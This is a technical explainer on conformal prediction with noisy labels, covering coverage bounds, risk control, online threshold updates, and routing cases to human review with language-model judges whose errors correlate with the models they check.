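When the label is a number, such as the diameter of a tumour, nearly every recorded value is slightly wrong. Coverage then depends on the size and direction of the errors, not on how many labels contain one. Errors spread evenly around the true value usually make prediction intervals too wide. Errors that are mostly in one direction, or that pull values towards the average, can make the intervals miss the true value too often.

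### Errors that scatter around the true value

Suppose tumours that look alike on a scan have normally distributed diameters with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The instrument adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 mm, and an ideal model predicts the centre of the distribution. The recorded values have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118 mm. To contain 90% of them, the interval must extend 1.645 × 1.118 = 1.84 mm on either side of the prediction. This interval contains 93.4% of the true diameters, although 1.645 mm on either side would have been enough for 90%.

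| Standard deviation of the error | Half-width of the interval | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 mm | 90.0% |
| 0.25 mm | 1.70 mm | 91.0% |
| 0.5 mm | 1.84 mm | 93.4% |
| 1 mm | 2.33 mm | 98.0% |
| 2 mm | 3.68 mm | Over 99.9% |

Einbinder and colleagues prove that clean coverage is at least 1−α for any score under much more general conditions. At every input, the clean label must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the interval must contain that distribution's median, and the noise must be symmetric around zero.

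The reason is the same as for uncertain imputation. True values are more common just inside each end of the interval than just outside it, so errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a value move more values out of the interval than into it.

The condition on the median is weak, because symmetric noise does not move the median and any interval that contains more than half of the recorded values must include it. The condition that the distribution has a single peak matters more. If tumours that look alike measure either about 10 mm or about 20 mm, an interval may end just short of one peak, and the noise then moves values into the interval.

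The appendix of the journal article states the result for any noise with mean zero, but the proof uses symmetry, and the result can fail when the noise is asymmetric. Suppose the instrument reads 0.5 mm low in 98% of cases and 24.5 mm high in the other 2%, so its average error is zero. A model trained on these readings would centre its intervals about 0.5 mm too low. If these intervals extend 1.74 mm each way, they contain 90% of the recorded values but only 88% of the true ones.

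### Biased errors and errors that shrink the spread

The effect of a constant bias depends on whether the model has learned it. Suppose the instrument always reads 1 mm too high and has no other error. A model trained on correct diameters predicts the right centre, so the bias raises the calibration scores. The threshold rises to 2.28 mm, and clean coverage is 97.8%. A model trained on the biased readings also predicts 1 mm too high, so the bias cancels out of the calibration scores and the threshold is 1.645 mm. The interval runs from 0.645 mm below the true centre to 2.645 mm above it and contains only 74% of the true diameters.

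Noise that pulls values towards the average lowers coverage even if the model is perfect. Raters who avoid the ends of a scale produce such noise. If every recorded diameter lies a quarter of the way from the true value to the average, all scores shrink by a quarter. The threshold then falls to 1.23 mm and clean coverage to 78%. Labels written by another model may have the same fault, because predicted averages vary less than the values themselves.

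Einbinder and colleagues simulated these kinds of noise on artificial data with a few large outliers. They trained a random forest on 8,000 noisy examples to predict a lower and an upper limit for the label, calibrated on 2,000 more, and tested on 5,000 clean ones. The target coverage was 90%, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. They used the conformalized quantile regression (CQR) score, which measures how far a label lies outside the predicted limits and is negative when the label is inside them.

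Coverage tended to be too high under symmetric noise, even with extremely heavy tails, and also under mildly skewed noise with mean zero and noise that pushed labels away from the mean. Coverage fell below the target when the noise was always positive, and when it moved each label up to halfway towards the mean. When the model was trained on clean labels, the positive noise no longer caused under-coverage, but the noise that moved labels towards the mean still did. The researchers also swapped labels outside the model's intervals with labels inside them. Doing this to 7% of the labels reduced coverage to about 83%, which is the lower limit 1 − α − r.

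Einbinder and colleagues tested the theory on human judgements using the photograph ratings mentioned earlier, where the noisy label comes from 10 raters and the clean one from about 200. They trained neural networks on 34,000 noisy ratings and calibrated on 7,778 more. Over 30 runs, noisy calibration gave wider intervals than clean calibration and covered the clean rating more than 90% of the time, both with CQR and with the distance from the prediction as the score. As with CIFAR-10H, the design makes this outcome more likely and cannot detect faults that all raters share, such as avoiding extreme ratings.

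### Recovering narrower intervals

*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* estimates the threshold that clean labels would have given. The method requires the distribution of the label errors, which must not depend on the input once the true value is known. For any value v and candidate threshold q, the user can calculate how often the interval contains v among cases with each recorded label. These frequencies, weighted by how common each recorded label is, form a blurred version of the curve for true labels. The noise distribution determines the blur, so the algorithm can approximately reverse it to estimate clean coverage at q. The algorithm starts at the plain threshold and lowers q in small steps until the estimate drops below 1−α, then goes back one step.

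In the paper's experiments, models predict a person's age from hand scans or chest X-rays. The calibration labels had artificial, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation one fifth that of the true ages. The target coverage was 90%.

| Calibration | Hand scans: threshold | Hand scans: coverage | Chest X-rays: threshold | Chest X-rays: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 2.40 | 90.1% | 2.48 | 90.0% |
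| Plain, noisy labels | 3.31 | 94.1% | 3.73 | 96.1% |
| Corrected | 2.42 | 90.1% | 2.53 | 90.6% |

The correction removes nearly all of the excess. The published interval lengths do not match these thresholds, however. With one model and this score, mean length is proportional to the threshold, but for hand scans the corrected intervals are 12% longer than the clean ones, while the corrected threshold is less than 1% higher. The method has no finite-sample guarantee.

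If the noise level is unknown, the paper estimates it using a model trained on noisy labels to predict its own error variance. On very easy inputs, the true label hardly varies, so the predicted variance should come almost entirely from noise. Averaging the lowest 1% of predicted variances gave estimates of 0.205 and 0.314 for true noise levels of 0.2 and 0.3, and coverage stayed within half a percentage point of the target.

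If no inputs are that easy, the estimate includes real variation and is too high, so the correction removes too much. On the chest X-rays, assuming a noise level of 0.25 when the true level was 0.2 reduced coverage to 88.5%.

### Bounding an average loss

Some tasks need a measure of error other than the miss rate, such as how far a value lies outside the interval or what share of the objects in a photograph the set leaves out. Conformal risk control bounds the average of such a loss.

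Let λ control the size of the prediction sets, so that a larger λ gives larger sets and never increases the loss. Let B be the largest possible loss and α the average loss the user will accept. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n+1) ≤ α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this allows 99 misses among 999 cases at α = 0.1. The threshold is then the 900th smallest score, the same as in split conformal prediction.

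If the new case's loss were known, we could choose the smallest λ at which all n+1 losses average at most α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at this λ would be at most α. The actual rule assumes the worst possible loss B for the new case, so it never picks a smaller λ, and the bound still holds. With noisy calibration labels, the guarantee covers the loss measured against the noisy label.

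For numerical labels, the clean loss can be bounded under weak assumptions. Let the noise Z have mean zero and be independent of the input and the true value, and let the loss L be twice differentiable in the label. A Taylor expansion gives

L(Y+Z) = L(Y) + Z L′(Y) + ½Z² L″(ξ),

where ξ lies between Y and Y+Z. The middle term averages to zero. If the second derivative always lies between m and M, then

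noisy risk − ½M Var(Z) ≤ clean risk ≤ noisy risk − ½m Var(Z),

where "risk" means average loss. Einbinder and colleagues derive this bound for any model and any distribution of the true label.

If the loss is convex in the label, m is at least zero, and the clean risk cannot exceed the noisy risk. The same bound follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Suppose the loss is how far a diameter lies outside the interval, and the interval's upper end and the true diameter are both 20 mm. If the instrument reads 19 or 21 mm with equal probability, the average noisy loss is 0.5 mm, while the clean loss is zero. Because this loss is convex, its clean risk stays at or below the noisy risk even under the skewed instrument errors that reduced coverage to 88%.

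Two problems limit the use of this result. First, conformal risk control needs a largest possible loss, and a convex loss has one only if the labels have a limited range. But on a limited scale, errors near the ends cannot average zero, because a photograph that deserves a 10 can only be rated 10 or lower. Second, the ordinary miss indicator is not convex, since it jumps from 0 to 1 at the end of the interval and then stays flat.

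Einbinder and colleagues therefore also study a smooth loss that rises with the distance from the centre of the interval and then levels off. They tested their bounds on medical use data, protein data and artificial data with two sharp peaks, adding noise with a tenth of the labels' variance. On the artificial data, the clean risk exceeded the target, as they had intended, but stayed within the bound. They use Markov's inequality to turn the bound on the smooth loss into a bound on coverage, but admit that the coverage bound is loose. Another of their bounds uses the steepness of the clean density. This bound guarantees only about 54% coverage in the normal example with an error of 0.5 mm, where the actual coverage is 93%.

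### Missing objects and missing pixels

If a photograph shows several objects, a natural loss is the false-negative rate, the share of the true labels that the prediction set leaves out. Annotators may overlook some objects and list others that are not there. Einbinder and colleagues claim that, under four conditions, the clean false-negative rate is no higher than the noisy one.

1. Annotators are wrong about each label less than half the time.
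2. The photograph fully determines the true labels.
3. The number of recorded labels is fixed for each photograph.
4. The set holds the labels that annotators are most likely to record.

These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a photograph shows ten objects and annotators always overlook exactly one. They overlook a spoon 45% of the time and each of the other nine objects about 6% of the time. The prediction set lists everything except the spoon, so its true false-negative rate is 10%. Measured against the recorded labels, the set misses nothing when annotators overlooked the spoon and one label in nine otherwise, so its false-negative rate is 0.55/9, or 6.1%. The published proof fails because it cancels two terms that are not equal.

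The claim holds if annotators never record fewer labels than there are objects. Each real object is then more likely to be on the recorded list than any absent one. A set with at least as many labels as there are objects contains every object, so its clean rate is zero. A smaller set contains only real objects, and these cannot make up a larger share of the recorded list than of the true one, because the recorded list is at least as long.

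In the experiments, the error rate on clean labels stayed within the limit even where the conditions failed. For MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of objects, the researchers had individual annotators label 117 images, with a suggested limit of 30 seconds each. The annotators missed an average of 1.25 labels per image and wrongly added 0.5, so their lists tended to be too short. Calibration on 105 of these images kept the false-negative rate below the target on 40,000 images with the official labels.

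A second test used CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs labeled by people. These labels are wrong 40% of the time for 100 detailed classes and 25% of the time for 20 broad ones. The researchers combined four photographs into each test image, which therefore had up to four labels. The clean rate again met every target they tried.

A similar result holds for segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. The false-negative rate is no higher with clean pixel labels than with noisy ones if noise flips every label in an image independently and with the same probability, the true labels are independent given the image, and the prediction set contains the most likely pixels.

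However, the sets can become very large. If noise flips 10% of the pixels in a 10,000-pixel image where 1,000 pixels show a polyp, the recorded polyp consists of 900 real polyp pixels and 900 healthy pixels scattered over the rest of the image. A set that may miss only 10% of these 1,800 pixels must contain 80% of the healthy area, even if it contains the whole polyp. It would then mark 8,200 of the 10,000 pixels, and its clean false-negative rate would be zero.

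Einbinder and colleagues tested this on polyp images with a noise level of 10%, using 500 noisy images for calibration and 298 for testing. The clean rate stayed below the target when they flipped pixels independently, when they also flipped whole rectangles, and when they limited the noise to one rectangle. They say their theory guarantees these results, but it assumes that the noise is independent and has the same level at every pixel. Flipping whole rectangles violates the first assumption and limiting the noise to one rectangle violates the second, so the evidence for these two cases is only experimental.

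Random label errors cause the same excess caution when the loss is a wrong answer from a language model. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answers only when its certified error rate is low enough. Randomly flipping 10% of the correct/incorrect labels used for calibration cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the rate of error-limit violations from 0.11 to zero. Flipping 1% cut the share answered by only 1.9 percentage points.

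If a share f of the labels is flipped at random, a true error rate e appears as e + f(1−2e). With 10% flips, even perfect answers appear to be wrong 10% of the time. A lenient grader makes the error rate look lower than it is. If it accepts 30% of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, an apparent error rate of 10% means that 14.3% of the answers are wrong.

### Adjusting the threshold as data arrive

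Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that arrive one at a time and may drift. The method keeps a working miscoverage level αₜ, builds each set with it, and updates it once the label arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which enlarges the next sets, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss. A common variant moves the threshold itself:

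qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

Adding up these updates over T cases shows why the long-run miss rate approaches α. The number of misses minus αT equals (q_{T+1} − q₁)/η. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because once it exceeds 1, every set contains all labels, so every case is a hit and lowers the threshold. The miss rate therefore differs from α by at most about (1+η)/(ηT) for any sequence of data, which is 0.2 percentage points for η = 0.05 and 10,000 cases.

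With noisy labels, the same argument applies to the recorded misses. A false miss occurs when the set contains the true label but not the recorded one, and a false hit when it contains the recorded label but not the true one. In the long run,

clean miss rate = α − (false misses − false hits)/T.

More data only bring the method closer to this wrong rate. Under uniform noise, the rate differs from the target by the over-coverage in the exact equation for a fixed threshold, ε(1−α−G)/(1−ε), where the mean set fraction G is now averaged over time.

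*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* bounds the excess coverage by this term plus random error that vanishes over time. The paper includes an experiment with an untrained network, designed to cause under-coverage, but coverage stayed close to the 90% target, as the exact equation predicts for scores unrelated to the labels.

The earlier conditions for safe noise also apply here. Einbinder and colleagues show that if the expected clean loss is no higher than the noisy loss at every time and input, the long-run clean loss stays within the limit. In their test, a model predicted the distance to every point in a sequence of street images, with normally distributed noise added to each recorded distance. The share of true distances outside the intervals stayed within the target.

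### A corrected update for uniform noise

If the user knows ε, a change to the update removes the error. The threshold update is a gradient step on the pinball loss, which for a threshold q and a score s equals α(q−s) if q is at least s, and (1−α)(s−q) otherwise. The threshold with the smallest expected pinball loss is the 1−α quantile of the scores. Write ℓ(q, s) for this loss. The robust pinball loss is

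ℓ(q, S̃)/(1−ε) − ε/(K(1−ε)) × Σ ℓ(q, s(X, y)),

where the sum runs over all K labels y. The second term subtracts the average contribution of random labels. The expected value and gradient then equal those of the clean loss. The new update is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η/(1−ε) × [errₜ − α − ε(1 − α − |C|/K)],

where errₜ records whether the noisy label was outside the set C.

For K = 10, ε = 0.2, α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and one-label sets, the threshold rises by 0.046 when a set misses the recorded label and falls by 0.016 when it contains it. The threshold is stable when the sets miss 26% of the recorded labels. This is the right rate because one-label sets with 90% clean coverage contain 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded labels.

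The difference between the actual miss rate and α shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), compared with 1/T for the ordinary method with clean labels. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it is loose. For ε = 0.15, η = 0.05 and 95% probability, it allows a difference of up to 6.6 percentage points after 10,000 cases and 0.65 points after a million, but the measured differences were much smaller.

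The paper tested the update on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with artificial noise and a ResNet-18 classifier. The next table gives the results for a 90% target and gradually decreasing steps, averaged over four scores. The coverage error is the absolute distance from 90%.

| Data | ε | Coverage error, ordinary | Coverage error, robust | Set size, ordinary | Set size, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 4.1 points | 0.2 points | 6.5 | 3.0 |
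| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 8.4 points | 0.2 points | 29.4 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 4.5 points | 0.1 points | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 8.4 points | 0.2 points | 171.2 | 13.1 |

Correct average coverage doesn't imply useful sets. With constant steps of η = 0.05, the HPS score and ε = 0.05, the corrected sets on ImageNet still averaged 255 labels, compared with 16 for decreasing steps. Most of the 1,000 labels have HPS scores close to 1, so a single upward step can admit hundreds of them. (The paper also reports tests with other networks, but the results for DenseNet121 exactly repeat those for ResNet-18 with a different score, so they are probably a copying error.)

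### When the noise rate is unknown or changes

The robust update needs the right ε. In a test on CIFAR-10, the paper estimated ε without clean labels.

| True ε | Estimated ε | Coverage error, ordinary | Coverage error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 7.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 8.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 9.0 points | 2.3 points |

Even a rough estimate of the noise rate helps. An estimate that is too low leaves some over-coverage, while one that is too high, as in the second row, should push coverage below the target. If the noise rate changes over time and the user knows its current value, the update can use that value at each step, because the correction is right on average for each case separately.

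Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, drop the assumption of a known rate and allow any pattern of flipped hit-or-miss reports, whether from wrong labels, transmission errors or deliberate manipulation. Their bound for the ordinary update depends on the imbalance between false misses and false hits, plus a term for the drift of the threshold. If reports flip at random with probability 0.05 and the target coverage is 90%, the threshold settles where the true miss rate is 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%. If more than 10% of reports flip, the threshold rises without limit, because false misses keep arriving even when the sets contain every label.

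Their first method filters out reports that must be wrong. If the threshold is so high that the set contains all labels, the true outcome is a hit, and if the threshold is below every possible score, it is a miss. In both cases the method uses the known outcome instead of the report. This stops the runaway threshold and requires no knowledge of the noise. Wang and colleagues report coverage close to the 90% target on CIFAR-100, with much smaller sets than the ordinary update produces. Their second method adds a step that compensates for wrong reports, and its guarantee depends on how well that step works.

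However, the filter does not help with wrong labels. A set of all labels contains both the true and the recorded label, and an empty set contains neither, so the report is already correct in both cases. The filtered and ordinary updates are therefore identical, and an imbalance between false misses and false hits still shifts coverage. When the label noise rate is unknown and changing, a safer option is to verify a random sample of incoming cases and update the threshold only on those. The long-run miss rate on the verified cases then approaches α regardless of the noise, but the threshold adapts more slowly to drift.

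## Using prediction sets to decide what a human must review

A system can use prediction sets to divide work between a model and a person. If a set contains only one label, the system accepts it, and a person decides the other cases. The calibration labels often come from a fallible source, such as crowd workers, a weaker model, or a language-model judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs).

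Suppose a model sorts messages into harmful and harmless.

1. The supervisor labels a random sample of recent messages.
2. The user calibrates the threshold q on those labels at a chosen α.
3. For each new message, the system builds the prediction set and accepts the label if the set contains only one.
4. A person reviews every message whose set is empty or contains both labels.

*Set-valued policy learning*, the medical method mentioned earlier, treats this all-or-nothing handover as a special case. With more than two options, the person can get a shortlist instead of the full list. In a trauma dataset with two options, transfusion or none, the rule selected in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* left 15% of test cases to the clinician. It compared confidence limits for the two expected outcomes and was not conformal.

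The procedure doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because the prediction sets depend only on how the scores rank. If a model is overconfident but ranks cases as a calibrated model would, the threshold moves with the scores and the sets stay the same. A poor ranking still produces larger sets, so a person must review more cases.

An alternative to using prediction sets is to accept a label when the model's stated probability is at least 1−α, but this works only if the probabilities are accurate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this rule using GPT-4 to judge which of two summaries people prefer. Agreement with the human majority reached the 90% target in only 42% of 1,000 random data splits. On chatbot answers, agreement reached an 85% target in 0.1% of splits.

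### What coverage leaves open

Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 messages exactly meet a 90% coverage target, and 600 sets contain one label while 400 contain both. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all 100 misses fall among the 600 accepted messages, an error rate of 16.7%. If 5% of the calibration labels are wrong in the most harmful way, then by the disagreement-rate bound, clean coverage can drop to 85%. That makes 150 misses, or 25% of the 600 accepted messages.

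The error rate among accepted cases can reach (α + r)/a, where r is the disagreement rate and a is the share of cases accepted.

| Accepted out of 1,000 | Error rate with correct labels | Error rate with 5% adversely wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 600 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 300 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

With two labels and no empty sets, these are the actual error rates whenever coverage is at its limit. With more labels they are upper limits, because some of the sets that miss the true label may contain two or more labels, and a person reviews those.

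Lowering α is an inefficient way to limit errors among accepted messages. To guarantee at most 5% errors among 600 accepted messages, α + r must be at most 0.03, which is impossible if 5% of the labels may be wrong, because r would then be 0.05. Lowering α also enlarges the prediction sets, so the system accepts fewer messages. Controlling the error rate among accepted messages directly makes more sense.

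### Selecting outputs with a limited share of errors

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad outputs among those the system accepts. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply it to text from large models. They call an output aligned if it meets the user's criterion, such as agreement with an expert's report.

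Their method needs a reference set of outputs for which the user knows whether each is good. Part of this set trains a predictor of quality, using features such as how similar the model's repeated answers to the same question are. The other n reference outputs are for calibration. Each of the m new outputs gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs with a predicted quality at least as high) / (n+1).

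A small p-value means that few bad outputs look as good as this one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most αk/m, and accepts the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

For example, let n = 999, m = 1,000 and α = 0.05. Suppose that 29 bad calibration outputs look at least as good as the 600th best new output. That output's p-value is 30/1,000 = 0.03, which equals 0.05 × 600/1,000, so the procedure accepts at least 600 outputs. Judging by the calibration data, about 30 of these 600 are bad, or 5%.

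The theorem guarantees a false discovery rate of at most α, for any sample size and any model, if the quality labels are correct and each new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs. This rate is an average over batches, and a batch with no accepted outputs counts as having no errors. If the procedure accepts nothing in four batches out of five, 25% of the accepted outputs in the fifth could be wrong and the false discovery rate would still be 5%.

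Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, over 500 runs. About 25% of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers were wrong. With the error rate among accepted answers limited to 5%, the method accepted up to half of the correct answers, so a person would still have to review roughly 60% of all answers. OPT-13B, a weaker model, was wrong about half the time, and the method accepted almost none of its answers at the same limit. Using the model's own estimate of its correctness as the cut-off pushed the error rate above the limit and accepted fewer correct answers.

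They found that a few hundred reference outputs were enough. With only 100, their split leaves 30 for calibration, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. At α = 0.05, the procedure must then accept either at least 65% of a batch or none of it. With 500 reference outputs, that minimum falls to about 13%.

Their second test used chest X-ray reports written by a model. A report counted as good if at least 12 of 14 findings matched the radiologist's report. The error rate again stayed within the limit, though the method accepted a smaller share of the good reports. Another model, CheXbert, extracted the findings from both reports, and Gui and colleagues acknowledge that its labels can differ from a human evaluator's. The guarantee therefore applies to whether a report is good according to CheXbert's labels.

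### Trusting a judge only when it is confident

Jung and colleagues bound a slightly different quantity, how often a judge agrees with the human majority on the cases it decides. Their method guarantees agreement on at least a share 1−α of those cases, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set.

The algorithm starts with a high confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the judge's disagreements with people among the calibration cases above the threshold and computes an exact upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate. When this limit exceeds α, the algorithm stops and keeps the previous threshold. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, 20 disagreements in 300 cases give an upper limit of about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. If the next step gives 27 in 320, the limit is about 11% and the algorithm returns to the threshold that gave 20 in 300.

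The researchers estimate a judge's confidence by simulating annotators. They prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example judgments in the style of a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. A cheap judge handles each case first, and the case goes to a stronger judge if the first one's confidence is too low. If no judge's confidence is high enough, the system abstains, and a person can decide.

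The calibration sets contained 500 cases with human preferences.

| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases judged | Splits that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Both success rates match the intended 90%. GPT-4 judging every pair of chatbot answers agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

The cases the judges leave for review are hard for people too. Among chatbot answers, the average share of annotators who chose the majority answer was 90% for the cases the judges decided and 82% for those they left. If the judges decide 600 of 1,000 cases and agree with the majority on 90% of them, they disagree with it on 60. A single reviewer for each of the other 400 would disagree with it on about 74. Review may therefore need several people per case to be more reliable than the judges' automatic decisions.

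### When the labels used for selection are wrong

With noisy labels, all these methods count disagreements with the supervisor instead of true errors. Among any group of accepted cases,

measured error rate − true error rate = c − b,

where c is the share of cases in which the model is right but the recorded label is wrong, and b is the share in which both give the same wrong label. If c is larger, the system is too strict and sends people more cases than necessary. If b is larger, it accepts too many errors.

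In the earlier hospital example, the model and the annotator gave the same wrong label to 10% of scans, and the model alone was wrong on another 5%. Here b is 10% and c is zero. Because the measured error rate is 5%, conformal selection with a 6% limit would accept nearly all scans, but 15% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

Random label errors have the opposite effect and make the procedure accept too few cases. With four classes and uniform noise of ε = 0.1, even perfect predictions disagree with 7.5% of the recorded labels, so with a 5% limit and a large calibration set, the procedure would accept almost no cases. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) shows both effects in simulations of selecting cases with high numerical values. Symmetric measurement errors reduced the share of good cases found by more than 20%, while errors that made the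 recorded values too high pushed the false discovery rate well above its limit.

Their correction for classification limits the false discovery rate using weights. For each calibration case with predicted class k whose recorded label disagrees with the prediction, the weight is

w(x) = P(Y ≠ k | X = x) / P(Ỹ ≠ k | X = x).

The method adds up these weights of the calibration cases whose uncertainty is below a cut-off, scales the sum to the number of new cases, and divides it by the number of new cases below the same cut-off. The result estimates the true error rate among the accepted cases. The method then chooses the largest cut-off for which the estimate is at most α.

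In the example with four classes, a disagreement with a prediction that has a 99% chance of being right gets a weight of 0.12, because it is probably a labelling error. At a 90% chance, the weight is 0.61. These weights require good estimates of the true class probabilities and of the noise, so the user loses the advantage of not needing calibrated probabilities. For uniform noise there is a simpler rule that needs only ε. It accepts cases as long as the measured error rate is at most

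α + ε(1 − α − 1/K),

which is 12% here for a true limit of 5%.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the weights are known or their estimates converge to the true values. The weights must also be bounded, which excludes inputs where the model may be wrong but the supervisor never disagrees with it, because the weight's denominator is then zero. Yu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a classifier agrees with the noisy labels no more often than with the true ones, but the hospital's model violates this assumption.

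On CIFAR-10H, with one human label per image, the corrected and uncorrected methods all kept the false discovery rate within the 5% limit. With the correction, which assumed uniform noise, the methods accepted more of the correctly classified images. This is expected when annotators and the model mostly make different mistakes.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it limits | Form of guarantee | Calibration labels |
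|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label sets | Misses among all cases | Average over calibration sets | Correct, or a stricter α to allow for errors |
| Gui and colleagues | Expected share of bad outputs among accepted ones | Average over batches, any sample size | Correct |
| Jung and colleagues | Disagreement with the human majority among judged cases | Holds for a share 1−δ of calibration sets | Human majority preferences |
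| Yu and colleagues | Expected share of wrong labels among accepted ones | Large samples only | Noisy, with known or well-estimated noise |

### When a language model writes the labels

Language-model judges are cheap enough to label a whole calibration set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat judge outputs as ground truth or correct them with heuristics. Whether it is safe to treat the outputs as ground truth depends on how often the judge repeats the mistakes of the model it checks.

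Recent evidence suggests that strong models share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark. Although the three models come from different companies, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

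If one of these models supervised another, the measured error rate would be too low. On the safety pairs, each model is wrong about 29% of the time. With a correlation of 0.60, both are wrong on about 21% of pairs, so b is 21% and c is 8%. The measured error rate would be about 16%, little more than half the true rate. On RewardBench the gap is smaller, with a measured rate of about 6.4% instead of 8%.

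Weaker judges fail in a different way, by making too many errors. On RewardBench, the errors of small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models, but the small models were wrong on 34% of pairs. Scored against their labels, a frontier model with an 11% error rate would appear to be wrong about 35% of the time, and people would have to review nearly everything. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues' ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they provide only as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

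Part of the measured correlation may come from wrong reference labels, since two accurate judges will both appear wrong whenever the reference is wrong. If 4% of the references were wrong, two judges with independent errors and apparent error rates of 8% would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the references barely changed their estimate for the open-weight judges. This check is much less informative about the frontier models, because the open-weight judges make many more errors of their own.

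Confident errors matter most for a review rule, because the system accepts those cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier-like model that grades texts and returns only probabilities. They compared its 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with the verdicts of three language-model judges. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. For a second such model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

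If 600 accepted outputs contained 30 such errors and the judge repeated 96% of them, its labels would reveal only about one. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But the judges also repeated Jev's errors where the raters agreed.

Escalating from one model to another did little to fix this. When Jev answered first and a fast, low-priced language model handled the uncertain cases, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Cascades did save money, consistent with Jung and colleagues' results. A human reviewer at the end of a cascade helps mainly because they make different mistakes from the models.

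Earlier studies are consistent with this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may give high scores to clinical text with errors that its whole model family fails to recognise. Better judges may therefore reduce r but increase the share of the remaining errors that the checked model also makes.

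*Set-Valued Policy Learning* proposes a conformal method for labels written by an algorithm, possibly a foundation model. The method replaces each label with a random one with probability ρ, which raises the threshold if random labels score higher than the algorithm's. Coverage of an optimal treatment holds once ρ is large enough, but the user cannot compute the required value because it depends on the unknown true labels. The paper suggests choosing the ρ that gives the best estimated patient outcomes.

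In one simulation with four treatments, the algorithm that produced the labels chose an optimal treatment only 35% of the time. Even without random labels, the prediction sets almost always contained an optimal treatment, but they averaged 3.45 of the four treatments. The sets were large because the scores came from a separate model that disagreed with the bad labels. If both models had made the same mistakes, the labels would have scored low, and the sets could have been small and contained no optimal treatment. Random labels can enlarge such sets, but there is no way to tell from the data how many are needed.

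### When the inputs or the model change

All the guarantees above require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. For example, a system might accept 600 of 1,000 messages, with 30 errors among them. If new messages differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of 0.03, the system could accept 30 more errors per 1,000 messages. If it still accepts 600, the error rate among them could double from 5% to 10%.

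Moderate shifts between calibration and test data can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from a different group. Agreement still reached the target in more than 90% of runs, and the judges decided only slightly fewer cases. But the tasks and users came from the same source in both groups, so this result is weak evidence about new kinds of requests.

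Human review can distort the calibration data because people label only the cases that the system sends them. Adding those labels to the calibration set skews it toward hard cases, and mistakes among the accepted cases stay hidden because no one labels them. Auditing a random sample of all cases, including accepted ones, avoids both problems.

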